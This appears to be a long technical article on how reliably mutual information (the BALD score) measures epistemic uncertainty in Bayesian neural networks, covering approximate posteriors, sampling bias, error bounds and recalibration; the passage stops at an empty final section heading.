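# The reliability of mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in neural networks

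## What the measure is and why it depends on the posterior

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, rather than a single setting of them. Each setting gives its own prediction for an input. When settings that fit the training data about equally well give very different predictions, the data do not determine the answer. Researchers call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty, and the most widely used measure of it is the mutual information between the prediction and the parameters. They use this measure to choose which examples to label next, to flag inputs unlike the training data and to decide when a model should withhold an answer.

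Two people with the same data can compute different mutual information scores for the same input, because the score depends on the distribution over parameters, which the data alone do not determine. So it is fair to ask whether the score measures a property of the input and the data or the beliefs of whoever computed it.

### Entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a probability distribution p(θ) over the parameters θ that stands for what the modeller assumes before seeing any data. Each setting of the parameters also gives the training data D some probability, p(D | θ), which statisticians call the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

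p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The posterior is the product of the prior and the likelihood, rescaled so that its total is one. It is the distribution over the parameters θ given the data, and it shifts probability from parameter settings that explain the data poorly to settings that explain them well. To predict the label y of a new input x, the network averages the predictions p(y | x, θ) of all settings, weighting each by its posterior probability.

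Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the possible answers. For class probabilities p₁ to p_K, it equals −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, in bits. A prediction that puts all its probability on one class has an entropy of zero, an even split between two classes has 1 bit, and an even split over ten classes has about 3.3 bits.

High entropy in the averaged prediction can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome and would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of further tossing improves on a forecast of half heads and half tails. A scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is a similar case. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, typically because few training examples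 lie near the input, and more labelled examples could reduce it. Reducing aleatoric uncertainty requires richer data, such as additional measurements of each case, as Jain and Bates (2025) point out in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*.

### The formula and its computation

The mutual information score separates the two kinds by subtraction:

I(Y; θ | x, D) = H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) − E[H(p(y | x, θ))]

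Both expectations E are over the posterior. H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) is the total entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction. E[H(p(y | x, θ))] is the average entropy, the mean of the entropies of the predictions from individual parameter settings. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual reasoning before criticising it. Fixing θ removes all uncertainty about which setting is right, so any remaining entropy must be aleatoric. Since the right θ is unknown, the formula averages this remaining entropy over the posterior and subtracts the average from the total entropy to measure epistemic uncertainty.

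An equivalent form brings out the connection with disagreement. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is Σ p log₂(p/q). It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they part. Write p_θ for the prediction of one setting and p̄ for the averaged prediction. Then

E[KL(p_θ ‖ p̄)] = E[Σ p_θ log₂ p_θ] − Σ E[p_θ] log₂ p̄ = H(p̄) − E[H(p_θ)]

because E[p_θ] is p̄ itself. The score is therefore the average KL divergence of the single predictions from their mean. It cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed the total entropy, so with two classes it never rises above 1 bit.

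The expectations are integrals that nobody can solve exactly for a neural network, so practitioners estimate them from M samples. The computation for one input is as follows.

1. Draw M parameter settings from the posterior, or from whatever stands in for it.
2. Run the input through the network once with each setting (a forward pass) and record the M lists of class probabilities.
3. Average the lists class by class and compute the entropy of the result, which is the total entropy.
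4. Compute the entropy of each list separately and average the M values, which gives the average entropy.
5. Subtract the average entropy from the total entropy.

If four passes on a photograph give "cat" the probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, with "dog" as the only alternative, the mean is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. The individual predictions are confident, with entropies of 0.29, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.29 bits, which average 0.38. The score is the difference, 0.62 bits. If all four passes on another photograph give 0.5, the total and average entropies are both 1 bit, so the score is zero. The mean prediction is the same for both photographs, so the scores differ only because of the spread of the individual predictions.

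More passes remove only part of the error. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, wrote out this estimator together with its limit: as the number of passes grows, the estimate converges to the score under the distribution that supplied the samples. If that distribution is only an approximate posterior, a million passes will give a very precise value of the approximate posterior's score, which may still be far from the exact one. (A handful of passes adds a sampling error on top.)

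### The same tosses under three priors

A coin with an unknown probability of heads, θ, shows exactly how the score depends on the posterior, because every quantity has an exact formula. The modeller chooses a Beta(a, b) prior for θ, from a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + t), so a and b act like counts of heads and tails seen before the first toss.

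Suppose three modellers hold different beliefs about a coin. The first holds Beta(0.1, 0.1), which concentrates probability near 0 and 1. This modeller expects a trick coin that nearly always lands the same way, but doesn't know which way. The second holds Beta(1, 1), which is flat. The third trusts coins to be roughly fair and holds Beta(10, 10), which concentrates probability around one half. Whenever a and b are equal, the total entropy is exactly 1 bit and the average entropy is [ψ(2a + 1) − ψ(a + 1)] / ln 2, where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The scores, in bits, are as follows.

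| Prior | Before any toss | After 4 heads, 4 tails | After 40 heads, 40 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.083 | 0.0089 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.28 | 0.069 | 0.0087 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.0072 |

At every stage in the table, all three modellers give heads a probability of one half, so they would accept the same bets on the next toss. They disagree about how much of that 1 bit of uncertainty is epistemic. The modeller who believes in trick coins expects the next toss to reveal nearly everything about the coin's bias, and one toss, whichever way it lands, reduces that modeller's mutual information from 0.81 to 0.22 bits. One toss changes very little for the modeller who believes in fair coins.

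The score measures how much one more outcome would teach someone who holds a particular posterior. Before any data, the largest score in the table is 23 times the smallest. That ratio falls to 3.3 after eight tosses and to about 1.2 after eighty. Jain and Bates prove a general result that explains the narrowing. They assume that the model is well specified, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces the true process behind the data, and that further regularity conditions hold. The leading term of the score then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and does not depend on the prior. For a fair coin that term is about 0.72/n bits, or 0.0090 after eighty tosses, which is close to the values in the last column.

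Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, and in such networks the prior can still matter after training. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) argue in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that the prior tends to set the scale of the posterior in large networks, although they also found that the prior's width had little effect on the performance of the averaged prediction. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a stable score, just as the three modellers of the coin agree on every forecast but disagree on the score.

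Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, write that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if both the prior and the likelihood are well specified. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat it as a subjective estimate of how far the entropy of the prediction would fall if the model could learn from unlimited data. They tested the estimate on models that allowed exact inference and were guaranteed to converge to the true data-generating process with enough data, and it could still be far off when data were scarce. An exact posterior therefore ensures only that mutual information reflects the model's beliefs, which may be wrong.

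### Why deep networks need an approximate posterior

Two numbers are enough to write down the coin's posterior, but no such formula exists for a deep network. As Izmailov and colleagues explain, the averaged prediction is an integral over a space with millions of dimensions, in which the posterior has many separate peaks, and the integral has no closed form. Evaluating it on a grid is also infeasible, because just ten values for each of a million parameters would give 10 to the power of one million points. Computing the score for a deep network therefore requires an approximate posterior, and most of the discussion concerns four methods.

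A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended five networks by default. They trained each network on the full training set in its own random order and averaged the predictions with equal weight. They presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Computing the score from an ensemble means treating its members as if they were samples from the posterior.

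Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Standard dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so repeated passes on one input give different answers, and each pass counts as one sample. Gal and colleagues justify this as a form of variational inference, which searches a restricted family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Dropout's family is narrow, and Gal and Smith acknowledge that the resulting distributions are less well calibrated than those from methods that need more computation.

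The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network and places a Gaussian distribution over its parameters, centred on their trained values. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where changing the parameters quickly worsens the fit to the data, and wide in directions where the fit hardly changes. Each forward pass then uses parameters drawn at random from this Gaussian. The method describes the posterior only near one of its peaks.

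Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the reference method, but it is computationally intensive. It simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and records its position from time to time as a sample. With a long enough run, the samples come from the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips for a 20-layer image classifier and for a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they did not propose the method for everyday use. Their runs also did not converge in every respect. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, separate runs agreed well by a standard check on about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but some individual weights settled around clearly different values.

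The method used to approximate the posterior affects the score even in tiny networks. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) used networks with two hidden layers of 20 units each. With the data and network held fixed, it compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with three settings of a method that needs less computation and minimises a divergence from the posterior. One setting divided the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did. The other two, including ordinary variational inference, did not.

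### From choosing experiments to scoring predictions

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed using the mutual information between data and parameter to measure how much information an experiment provides, when the aim is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. He took the idea from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2011) describes the unknown parameter as the transmitted signal and the sample as the noisy channel. Lindley's measure requires a prior from the outset. Each further observation adds less information, on average, than it would have added on its own. The falling columns of the coin table show the same effect.

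MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, brought measures of this kind to active learning, in which the learner chooses the data it learns from. All his criteria assume that the hypothesis space is correct, meaning that the true process is among those the model can represent. He warned that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

Up to that point the obvious way to calculate the information gain was to compare the entropy of the posterior now with its expected entropy after one more label:

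H(θ | D) − E[H(θ | D, x, y)]

That is hard to do when θ has many dimensions. It also requires a new posterior for every possible label of every candidate input, which means 10,000 posteriors for 1,000 candidates and ten classes. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the symmetry of mutual information to rewrite it as a difference between entropies of predictions, which requires only the current posterior. This is the form in use today. The difference is large when the model's averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions, which means that those predictions disagree. They therefore named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, and many papers call the resulting score the BALD score.

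Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, a family of models for smaller datasets. Gal and colleagues applied the score to deep image classifiers using Monte Carlo dropout. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, a network reached 5% test error with 335 labelled images when the images with the highest scores were chosen for labelling, compared with 835 when images were chosen at random. A simpler criterion, which selects the images whose most probable class has the lowest probability, did better still and needed 295.

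Depeweg and colleagues then used the formula to divide predictive uncertainty explicitly into an epistemic part, the entropy difference, and an aleatoric part, the average entropy. One of their experiments shows that the score depends on more than how much data there is. In a simulated control problem, the score peaked in a region where the system's behaviour was hard to learn, although data were scarcest elsewhere.

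Over these decades, what people used mutual information for changed. Lindley, MacKay, and Houlsby and colleagues wanted to know which observation would teach them most about the parameters, while current users mostly want to know how far to trust a prediction. Wimmer and colleagues note that the symmetry of mutual information permits this second reading, but success at the older task does not guarantee success at the newer one. In the simple models that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, mutual information was a better estimate of how much one more observation would reveal about the parameters than of how far the entropy of predictions would fall in the long run. That would explain how it can be useful for choosing which data to label and still be a poor estimate of reducible uncertainty.

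### Two tests of the score and three views of it

Datasets don't label inputs with their true epistemic uncertainty, so researchers judge the score by tasks in which it ought to help. In out-of-distribution detection, the task is to flag inputs that don't come from the training distribution, such as photographs of clothing sent to a network that has only seen digits. A good score should be higher on these inputs. In selective prediction, the model can abstain on inputs whose scores are too high and leave them to a human or a slower system. A good score for this task should be higher on inputs the model would get wrong. A score that does well on the first task can still do poorly on the second. For example, a model that has correctly learned that an image is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 will be wrong about half the time on such images, but its mutual information score for them will be near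 zero.

The usual metric for both tasks is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where a positive case is a foreign input in out-of-distribution detection and a wrong answer in selective prediction. A value of 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. If two foreign inputs score 0.6 and 0.3 bits and two familiar ones score 0.4 and 0.1, the foreign input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an approximate posterior that halves every score leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC is therefore evidence that the ranking is useful, but it does not establish that the number of bits is right.

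Researchers who accept the formula still disagree about whether to trust the scores that deep networks produce. Some consider the measure sound and blame the approximation. Gal and Smith, for example, attribute the blind spots they found in dropout's uncertainty to an imperfect approximate posterior. Jain and Bates argue that deep ensembles already come close enough to the exact score. Wimmer and colleagues object to the measure itself. They argue that it would fall short even with an exact posterior, because it responds to conflict between predictions and not to ignorance.

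## How an error in the posterior reaches the score

A mutual information score can be wrong for three reasons. The first is sampling error, which arises because practitioners average over a handful of networks instead of the whole distribution. The second is approximation error, which arises because those networks are not drawn from the exact posterior. The third is model error, which remains even with the exact posterior if the prior or the model is wrong. More forward passes reduce only the first error, and a more accurate approximate posterior reduces only the second.

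### Too few samples

The size of the sampling error follows from an expansion of the score for predictions that lie close together. Write the probability that one parameter setting gives to class k as p_k = p̄_k + δ_k, where p̄_k is the mean over the posterior and δ_k is that setting's deviation from it. In its KL form, the score is the average of Σ p_k ln(p_k / p̄_k). (Natural logarithms give the answer in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) For small u, ln(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2. With u = δ_k / p̄_k, each term of the sum becomes δ_k + δ_k² / (2p̄_k), plus smaller terms. The δ_k add up to zero over the classes because every prediction sums to one. Averaging the rest over the posterior gives

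I ≈ ½ Σ Var(p_k) / p̄_k

When the disagreement is small, the score is half the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, with each variance divided by that class's mean probability. The large-data formula of Jain and Bates has the same form. Dividing by the mean gives more weight to disagreement about improbable classes. A standard deviation of 0.01 in a class's probability adds 0.0001 nats to the score if the mean is 0.5, but 0.0025 nats if the mean is 0.02.

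The approximation is very good when the disagreement is mild. If half the settings give a class a probability of 0.55 and half give it 0.45, the formula yields 0.00500 nats and the exact score is 0.00501. It is less accurate when the disagreement is strong. For the photograph to which four passes gave probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05 for "cat", the formula yields 0.36 nats and the exact score is 0.43.

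Now suppose that only M independent samples are available. Their mean lies closer to them than the true mean does, so their variance around it averages only (1 − 1/M) times the true variance. The estimated score is therefore too low by the same factor:

average estimate ≈ (1 − 1/M) × I

The estimated score falls short of the true score by 20% for five networks, 10% for ten and 2% for fifty. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) give the exact shortfall as the expected KL divergence of the sample's mean prediction from the true mean prediction, and point out that no single factor corrects it in every case. For example, suppose each network is completely sure of its answer, and 1% of networks choose the second of two classes. The true score is 0.056 nats. Five networks all agree 95% of the time and then give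 a score of zero. The average estimate over all samples of five is 0.025 nats, which is 56% too low.

Christensen and colleagues use a standard correction, the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each network left out in turn:

corrected score = M × (score from all M) − (M − 1) × (average score from M − 1)

The jackknife removes the part of the bias that shrinks as 1/M and needs no further forward passes. In experiments, it made the average score nearly flat as the number of networks grew, except when there were fewer networks than classes. It can leave some bias when samples are few and predictions are near certainty. In the example with 1% dissenters, it reduces the shortfall only from 56% to 38%. *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Woo, 2022) instead fits a Dirichlet distribution, the many-class version of the coin's Beta distribution, to the sampled predictions,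 which gives an exact formula for the score. This method improved active learning on two collections of handwritten characters, but its accuracy depends on how well the Dirichlet distribution fits.

Random noise matters more than bias when the task is to rank inputs. If a two-class prediction varies roughly normally from network to network, an estimate from five networks has a standard deviation of about 71% of its average. If two inputs' true scores differ by a factor of two and their estimation errors are independent, five networks rank them in the wrong order about 26% of the time, and fifty networks less than 1% of the time. Christensen and colleagues found that adding networks improved the detection of image classes held out of training.

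Using few samples also caps the estimated score. The estimate is the mutual information between the label and the identity of the network that predicts it, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of networks. With five networks the cap is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, although the true score in a problem with 1,000 classes can reach ln 1,000 = 6.9. The cap compresses differences among the most uncertain inputs. Suppose each network confidently predicts a random class, drawn from 20 classes for one image and from 1,000 for another. The true scores are 3.0 and 6.9 nats, but the estimates from five networks average about 1.48 and 1.61.

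Using only a few networks also limits the score when they are nearly certain. Suppose four of five networks give the second of two classes zero probability and the fifth gives it 1%. The total entropy is 0.0144 nats, and the score is 0.0032. Christensen and colleagues prove that with two classes, no other set of five predictions with the same total entropy has a higher score, and they conjecture a similar limit for more classes. With unlimited networks, all 0.0144 nats could be epistemic, because one network in 500 could be certain of the second class and the rest certain of the first.

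This limit may help explain why larger and more confident networks tend to have lower scores. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters. The score's share of the total entropy fell to about 20% in the largest classifiers, and it rose when they added networks. They consider the limit one of several causes of the decline.

### Samples from the wrong distribution

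Bounding the difference between the scores of an approximate posterior and the exact one requires a measure of distance between the two distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the approximate posterior is within total variation distance ε of the exact one and there are K classes.

The average entropy is a mean over the posterior of entropies that each lie between 0 and ln K, so moving a share ε of the posterior probability changes it by at most ε ln K.

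The total entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is a mean over the posterior and so moves by at most ε in total variation. *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* (Sason, 2012) gives a short proof of a known inequality that limits the resulting change in entropy to ε ln(K − 1) + h(ε), where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) is the entropy of a two-way outcome with probabilities ε and 1 − ε. The proof pairs a random label from one prediction with a random label from the other so that the two differ with probability at most ε. Given the first label, the uncertainty about the second is at most h(ε) for whether it differs, plus ε ln(K − 1) for which other class it is.

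The two limits together give

|approximate score − exact score| ≤ ε ln K + ε ln(K − 1) + h(ε)

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the three terms are 0.23, 0.22 and 0.33, so the bound is about 0.78 nats. Most scores in practice are smaller than that. Even for an ensemble of ten networks, Christensen and colleagues found many CIFAR-10 images with scores near zero. Reducing ε to 0.01 still allows an error of 0.10 nats, so the bound guarantees little about any individual score.

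A better proof could not tighten this bound much, because errors nearly this large can occur. Suppose the exact posterior puts 90% of its probability on settings that assign probability 1 to class 1, and divides the other 10% equally among settings that do the same for each of the nine other classes. Its score is 0.1 × ln 9 + h(0.1) = 0.54 nats. An approximate posterior restricted to the class 1 settings is at a distance of exactly 0.1 from the exact posterior and has a score of zero.

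### Why a variational objective gives little assurance

Variational inference selects its approximate posterior q by minimising the KL divergence of q from the exact posterior, so a low divergence might seem to guarantee an accurate score. Pinsker's inequality supplies the link, since total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). But guaranteeing ε = 0.1 in this way requires a divergence of 0.02 nats or less, and training does not reveal the divergence. As *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) sets out,

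KL(q ‖ posterior) = ln p(D) − ELBO

Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which equals ln p(D), the log probability of the data under the whole model, minus the KL divergence from the approximation q to the posterior. Because ln p(D) is constant, a rising ELBO means that q is getting closer to the posterior. But nobody can compute ln p(D) for a deep network, so the remaining distance is unknown.

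Even if the divergence were known, it would be a poor guide to the error in the score. Suppose a million parameters vary independently and normally in the posterior, and the approximation makes each standard deviation 1% too large. The divergence is then about 100 nats, too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound, since total variation distance never exceeds 1. But if predictions respond roughly linearly to the parameters, the small-spread formula implies that every score is only about 2% too high. In the ten-class example above, by contrast, the approximation reduces the score from 0.54 nats to zero with a divergence of only 0.11 nats. The divergence is so small because KL divergence in this direction penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for leaving out a region that the posterior covers.

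Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2018), in *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations*, prove a related result for variances. A normal approximation can have a divergence below 0.802 nats from a heavy-tailed posterior even when the posterior's variance is arbitrarily many times larger. Huggins and colleagues expect moderate divergences in many applications, because variational methods search restricted families of distributions. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2025), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove an impossibility theorem for the common family that treats parameters as independent. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is bounded, but the relative error in a small score can still be very large.

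Better checks exist for some models. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019), Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues derive bounds on the errors in posterior means and uncertainties. Practitioners can compute these bounds after fitting. They demonstrate the method on a robust regression and a multilevel model, both far simpler than a deep network.

### What theory proves about the approximate score

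*Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (Futami, Iwata and colleagues, 2022) relates the score under an approximate posterior to prediction error, measured as excess risk, which is the extra loss a predictor incurs compared with the best possible predictor. For classification, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the true label.

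Their first theorem assumes that the true parameters are drawn at random from the approximate posterior. Under this assumption, the expected loss is the total entropy when using the averaged prediction and the average entropy when the true parameters are known. The score is the difference between the two, so it exactly equals the excess risk of the averaged prediction. The theorem holds for any approximate posterior, however poor, so it cannot show that the assumption is close to true.

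Another theorem makes that connection under stronger assumptions. The model must be well specified, and the difference in loss between a sampled setting and the true one must not have heavy tails. A constant σ² limits how widely this difference varies. Then

real excess risk of the averaged prediction + score ≤ √(2σ² × real excess risk of a single draw)

If single models drawn from the approximate posterior improve with N training examples as standard learning theory allows, the score shrinks towards zero at least as fast as √(ln N / N^α), up to a constant, with α between one half and one. Futami and colleagues present this as the first such convergence rate for approximate posteriors.

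The theorem limits the score only from above, so the score can still be too low. An approximate posterior concentrated on one wrong parameter setting gives every input a score of zero and still satisfies the inequality. Futami and colleagues describe the usual measures as lower bounds on excess risk, which fits the common finding that they underestimate epistemic uncertainty. For squared loss that description is exact, because the excess risk of a single draw equals the excess risk of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions. For classification the right-hand side of the inequality is a square root, so the theorem alone does not prevent the score from exceeding the excess risk.

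Squared loss also shows why variational training can make the spread too small. For a target y and a prediction f that varies under q,

E[(y − f)²] = (y − E[f])² + Var(f)

The usual objective averages the loss over q, so it penalizes disagreement at the training inputs as heavily as the error of the mean prediction. A second term counteracts this by pulling q towards the prior. Futami and colleagues gave the variance a smaller weight λ and compared the results on regression tasks with ensembles of 20 networks. On data from a power plant, 95% prediction intervals from one existing method contained only 43% of the test values. With λ = 0.05 they contained 96%, and with λ = 0 they contained 99% but were more than twice as wide. The typical prediction error hardly changed, staying between 3.66 and 3.78. The choice of objective therefore largely determined the level of uncertainty, and accuracy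 gave almost no indication of which level was right.

Futami (2025) extends this analysis in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Excess Risk in Variational Inference*. Existing variational objectives restrain the variance and the mutual information in different ways, so they differ in how well they estimate epistemic uncertainty.

### A wrong model or prior

An exact posterior distributes probability only among the explanations that the model contains. If all of them are wrong in the same way, their predictions can be nearly identical, which makes the score low. Suppose a coin-tossing machine alternates between heads and tails, and a modeller with a flat prior assumes independent tosses. After 40 heads and 40 tails, the modeller's total entropy is 1 bit and the score is 0.0087 bits, just as for a fair coin. The modeller attributes almost all the uncertainty to chance, although a model with memory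 could predict every toss. More data of the same kind would lower the score further.

*Position* (2025), which argues that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, shows the same failure in a deep ensemble. On synthetic data with almost no noise, the networks shared a systematic error in their mean prediction. The ensemble fitted this error as noise, so its aleatoric estimate was too high while its epistemic estimate stayed low. The paper traces this bias partly to features that most methods include on purpose, such as the priors on the weights of Bayesian networks and the regularisation in Monte Carlo dropout.

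It is debatable how serious this is for large networks. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, accept that when a model class is too restricted, its error is counted as aleatoric uncertainty. But they argue that the problem disappears with sufficiently expressive models, because a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function. This answers the objection about what a network can represent, but not the one about regularisation, because a network that could represent the right function may still not learn it from limited data.

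Model error also makes it less clear what the score should be compared with. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* compares it with the reduction in uncertainty after unlimited further data. If the model is well specified and updating is exact, this reduction need not depend on the data-collection plan, as long as the inputs cover the input space densely. With any error in the model or the updating, it does depend on the plan, so two plans can leave different amounts of uncertainty in the end even though the score computed today is the same for both.

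### Level and ranking

The harm from these errors depends on how someone uses the score. A fixed threshold, such as "refer every input above 0.10 nats to a human", requires accurate values, while AUROC depends only on their order. For example, if the exact scores are 0.05 nats for a familiar input and 0.12 for an unfamiliar one, an error that lowers the second score to between 0.05 and 0.10 prevents the referral without changing the order.

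| Scores | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input | AUROC for the pair | Referred at 0.10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.05 | 0.12 | 100% | Unfamiliar input |
| All reduced by 20% | 0.04 | 0.096 | 100% | Neither |
| Only the unfamiliar input reduced | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0% | Neither |

The middle row shows the average bias from using five networks. The original threshold no longer works there, but a threshold of 0.08 would. No threshold works for the last row, because the familiar input now has the higher score.

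An ordinary error in the posterior can produce that reversal. Suppose the training data closely constrain the combination of parameters that the familiar input's prediction depends on, but hardly constrain the combination that the unfamiliar input's prediction depends on. Suppose also that the approximate posterior has the correct standard deviation along the first combination but half the correct standard deviation along the second. The variance of the unfamiliar input's prediction then falls to a quarter of its correct value, and by the small-spread formula its score falls from 0.12 to 0.03. If both distributions are normal, this error adds only 0.32 nats to the KL divergence, whereas the harmless 1% errors in a million parameters add about 100.

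Existing theory explains the overall level of the score better than how the score ranks inputs. According to *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty* (2023), earlier bounds on the score use the information that the training data carry about the parameters. That quantity does not depend on the test input, so the bounds cannot explain why inputs unlike the training data should score higher. The paper proposes a formal measure of how sensitive the score is to this difference between test and training data, and a new bound that includes interactions between training points.

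Recalibration after training is a possible remedy, but its usual form, temperature scaling, corrects only the level. It divides a network's logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities, by a constant chosen on held-out data. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that this makes confidence more accurate on familiar data but does not by itself reveal gaps in what the model has learned.

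Heiss and colleagues use two constants in a method they call JUCAL, short for Joint Uncertainty Calibration. If f_m is the vector of logits from network m and f̄ is the mean over M networks, the recalibrated prediction is

p̄ = (1/M) Σ softmax( [f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)] / c₁ )

where softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. The constant c₁ acts as an ordinary temperature and mainly changes the aleatoric part. The constant c₂ stretches or shrinks the disagreement between networks. JUCAL tries a grid of pairs and keeps the one that gives the lowest average loss −ln p on held-out labelled data.

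An example with two networks and two classes shows the effect. Let the log-odds of the first class be x for one network and 3x for the other, where x measures distance from the training data. At x = 1 the score is 0.050 nats. At x = 3 the log-odds differ three times as much, but the score falls to 0.016 because both networks are so confident of the same class. Setting c₂ = 2 while c₁ stays at 1 doubles the difference between the log-odds without changing their mean, so they become 0 and 4x. The score is then 0.18 at x = 1 and 0.22 at x = 3, so the more distant input now ranks higher. The average entropy of the two networks' predictions at x = 1 rises only from 0.387 to 0.392 nats.

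Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a 10% version, using ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models. JUCAL reduced test loss by up to 15%, and five recalibrated models could outperform fifty with ordinary temperature scaling. It also reduced the gap between AUROC and 100% by up to 40%, whereas temperature scaling of the averaged prediction left AUROC unchanged. This AUROC measures how well the predicted probabilities separate each class from the rest, so the result is not direct evidence that the mutual information score ranks unfamiliar inputs better.

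The evidence on the score itself was encouraging but less conclusive. With 50 models, the recalibrated score fell on all six tasks when the training data grew from 10% to the full set, while the average entropy did not fall systematically. But Heiss and colleagues call the values noisy and hard to compare across datasets and ensembles.

JUCAL can only scale disagreement that the ensemble already has. When the spread is small, setting c₂ = 2 multiplies every score by about four, so the reversed pair in the table would rise from 0.05 and 0.03 to about 0.20 and 0.12 and stay in the wrong order. If approximating the posterior has removed all disagreement on an unfamiliar input, no value of c₂ can restore it. The held-out data used to set c₂ also normally come from the same distribution as the training data, so they contain little information about how much the networks should disagree on inputs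 from outside it.

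## The view that the measure is sound and the approximation is at fault

The correct mutual information score for a photograph depends on the prior, so there is no reference value to check a network's score against. Probability theory does, however, limit how the score can change as a model receives more data. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) used this limit to test the scores of trained networks. They proposed two rules: the score should not rise when the training set grows (the data rule), and it should not fall when the model grows (the size rule). Their networks often broke the data rule and nearly always broke the size rule. Fellaji and colleagues concluded that the measure is sound and that the approximate posteriors are poor.

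### What exact updating guarantees

The data rule comes from a theorem about exact Bayesian updating. Let Y be the unknown label of a test input x, and Y′ the label that a new training input x′ is about to receive. The existing data D and both inputs stay fixed, so the formulas below leave them out. The chain rule of mutual information divides up what θ and Y′ jointly reveal about Y, and it can take the two in either order:

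I(Y; θ, Y′) = I(Y; θ) + I(Y; Y′ | θ)

I(Y; θ, Y′) = I(Y; Y′) + I(Y; θ | Y′)

For a given θ, the model treats the two labels as independent, so I(Y; Y′ | θ) is zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives

I(Y; θ) − I(Y; θ | Y′) = I(Y; Y′) ≥ 0

Here I(Y; θ) is the current score and I(Y; θ | Y′) is the score the modeller expects after seeing the new label. The expected drop equals the information the new label carries about the test label, so it cannot be negative. It is zero if the new label is irrelevant to x. Repeating the argument label by label extends it to a batch of any size.

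A particular label can still raise the score. Suppose a modeller is 95% sure that a coin is fair and gives the other 5% to a trick coin that lands heads 99% of the time. The score is 0.044 bits. A head makes the trick coin more plausible and raises the score to 0.081 bits, while a tail nearly rules the trick coin out and lowers the score to 0.001 bits. The modeller gives heads a probability of 52%, so the expected score after one toss is 0.043 bits, slightly below the starting value, as the theorem requires.

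### What trained networks do

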